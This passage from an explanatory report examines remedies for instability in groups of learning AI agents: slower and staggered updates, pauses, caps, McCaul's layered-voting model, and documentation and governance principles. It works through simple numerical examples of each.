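Weaker influence also makes it harder for one well-informed agent to correct a group. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on a choice between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and facts known to only one agent each favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of other models. Agents working alone with all the facts were almost always right.

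### Slower and staggered updates

Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators of the most important systems might limit the size and frequency of learning updates, or control whether agents update at the same time. Whether these measures work depends on the kind of instability.

Smaller steps prevent overshooting on a shared resource, as the server example showed, but they do not stabilise agents that reinforce one another. If the four agents with influences of 0.4 move only a tenth of the way to their new bids each round, the eigenvalue falls from 1.2 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.02. The disturbance still grows, but by 2% per round instead of 20%, so operators have about nine times as long to notice it.

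Staggering has the same limitation. It stops identical programs from all correcting the same error at once. But if the four agents each start 10 above their usual bids and take turns, the first moves to 12 above, the second to 12.8, the third to 13.9 and the fourth to 15.5. By the end of the round, they are further from their usual bids than if they had all moved together.

Both remedies have drawbacks. Slower agents take longer to adapt to real changes, including attacks. Staggered retraining leaves several versions of an agent running side by side, and someone has to check that they work together.

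### Pauses and caps

Regulators could also require systems to pause, or to return to earlier strategies, when their behaviour crosses a threshold. Hammond and colleagues cite the temporary halt in trading during the 2010 flash crash as an example.

Resetting the agents to an earlier state does not change the eigenvalue. In the group of four, a deviation of 0.01 grows past 1 after 26 rounds, and if a reset brings it back to 0.01, it passes 1 again 26 rounds later. A pause helps more if something useful happens during it, such as new buyers arriving or an operator changing the agents' instructions. However, a pause also interrupts legitimate work, and an attacker might trigger one deliberately.

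A cap limits the number of agents. The largest stable group has three agents if every influence is 0.4, and 100 if every influence is 0.01. If agents divide a fixed total influence among themselves, a cap loses the work of the excluded agents without adding any stability. Owners could also get around a cap by running fewer agents that each do more. On the job queue, a limit on requests per minute would have addressed the problem more directly than a limit on agents.

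Hammond and colleagues mention a softer version of a cap, similar to congestion pricing, that raises the price of taking part when many agents are active. But agents that respond to an outdated price could overshoot, as they do when they respond to outdated readings of a server's load.

### Adding layers

Another way to reduce a large group's response is to place layers between the agents and the decision. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (McCaul, 2026) analyses a population that repeatedly votes to raise or lower a shared setting, seeing the effect of each vote before the next.

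In this model, a larger group reacts more strongly to the same small error. As in the naming game, a slight shared preference is more likely to prevail in a large group. The gain, which is the size of the correction per unit of error, is approximately

αβ√(2N/π)

Here N is the number of agents, β is how sensitive each one is to the error, and α is how far a unanimous vote moves the setting. Quadrupling the number of agents therefore doubles the gain. Above a critical gain, the group overcorrects, and the setting flips back and forth after every vote. In one of McCaul's simulations, the disturbance died out with 51 agents but became a lasting cycle with 249.

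This √N has a different origin from May's, which comes from random interactions. The agents here are identical, and the gain grows with their number because a majority vote turns a small lead into a full decision. If the setting moved in proportion to the average vote instead, the gain would be αβ for any number of agents.

Grouping the votes lowers the gain. If agents vote in groups of three, each group's winning choice counts as one vote in another group of three, and so on, then each layer multiplies a small bias by 1.5. With 729 agents in six layers, the gain is about 11 times αβ, compared with about 22 times αβ for a single vote. If a single vote became unstable just above 101 agents, 243 agents voting in five layers of threes would still be stable. The gain still grows with N, so a large enough population would become unstable even with grouped votes.

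To stay stable at any size, McCaul's hierarchy needs layers that each weaken the signal by a fixed fraction, and the number of layers must grow with the logarithm of N. If each layer passes on 80% of the signal, multiplying the number of agents by 100 requires 11 more layers. The stability comes from the weakening rather than the hierarchy itself, because according to McCaul's equation, a single vote would have the same gain if α were smaller by the same factor.

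Each added layer also delays corrections. In an example with 301 agents and a deadline of four rounds, three or four layers stop the cycle and deliver corrections in time. With two layers the setting keeps cycling, and with five no correction reaches the top before the deadline. However, the stability calculation behind these numbers assumes that layers act instantly. McCaul notes that if each layer takes a full round, stability no longer depends on the gain alone. Agents that act on old information overshoot more easily, so slow layers could bring back some of the instability they are meant to remove.

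Alternatively, agents can vote less often, which gives the environment time to respond before the next correction. Suppose the environment eventually moves half as far as the setting, and agents compare the environment with the setting itself. Waiting for the environment to settle then doubles the critical gain compared with voting almost continuously, which allows about four times as many agents. However, errors go uncorrected between votes.

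McCaul proposes tracking the ratio of the measured gain to the critical gain, and expects instability when it exceeds 1. Calculating the ratio requires measuring separately how strongly the group reacts to errors and how quickly the environment settles. McCaul has so far tested the theory only in simulations without AI agents. In Anthropic's game project, appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference to the results, but the experiment did not test whether the hierarchy damped disturbances.

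### Rules and responsibilities

Documentation would also have to change, because the "model cards" developers often use each describe a single system that does not change after training. For agents that keep learning, Hammond and colleagues suggest adding "ecosystem graphs", which map how AI systems depend on one another, and "reward reports", which record what a learning system optimises and how it changes.

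An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing AI agents, one of which is multi-agent stability. Under this principle, developers should set rules for how agents delegate tasks and share context, and work out how errors could spread. Organisations that deploy agents should test for behaviour that appears only when the agents interact, even if each agent is safe on its own. The principle sets no numerical threshold, and it is broader than stability in the technical sense because it covers coordination failures and one-off cascades as well as feedback loops.

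A company that runs all the agents itself could use an influence matrix to test part of this principle. In a market with several owners, no firm can change a competitor's bids to see what happens, so the test would need a regulator with access to all the agents or a simulation that the firms share.
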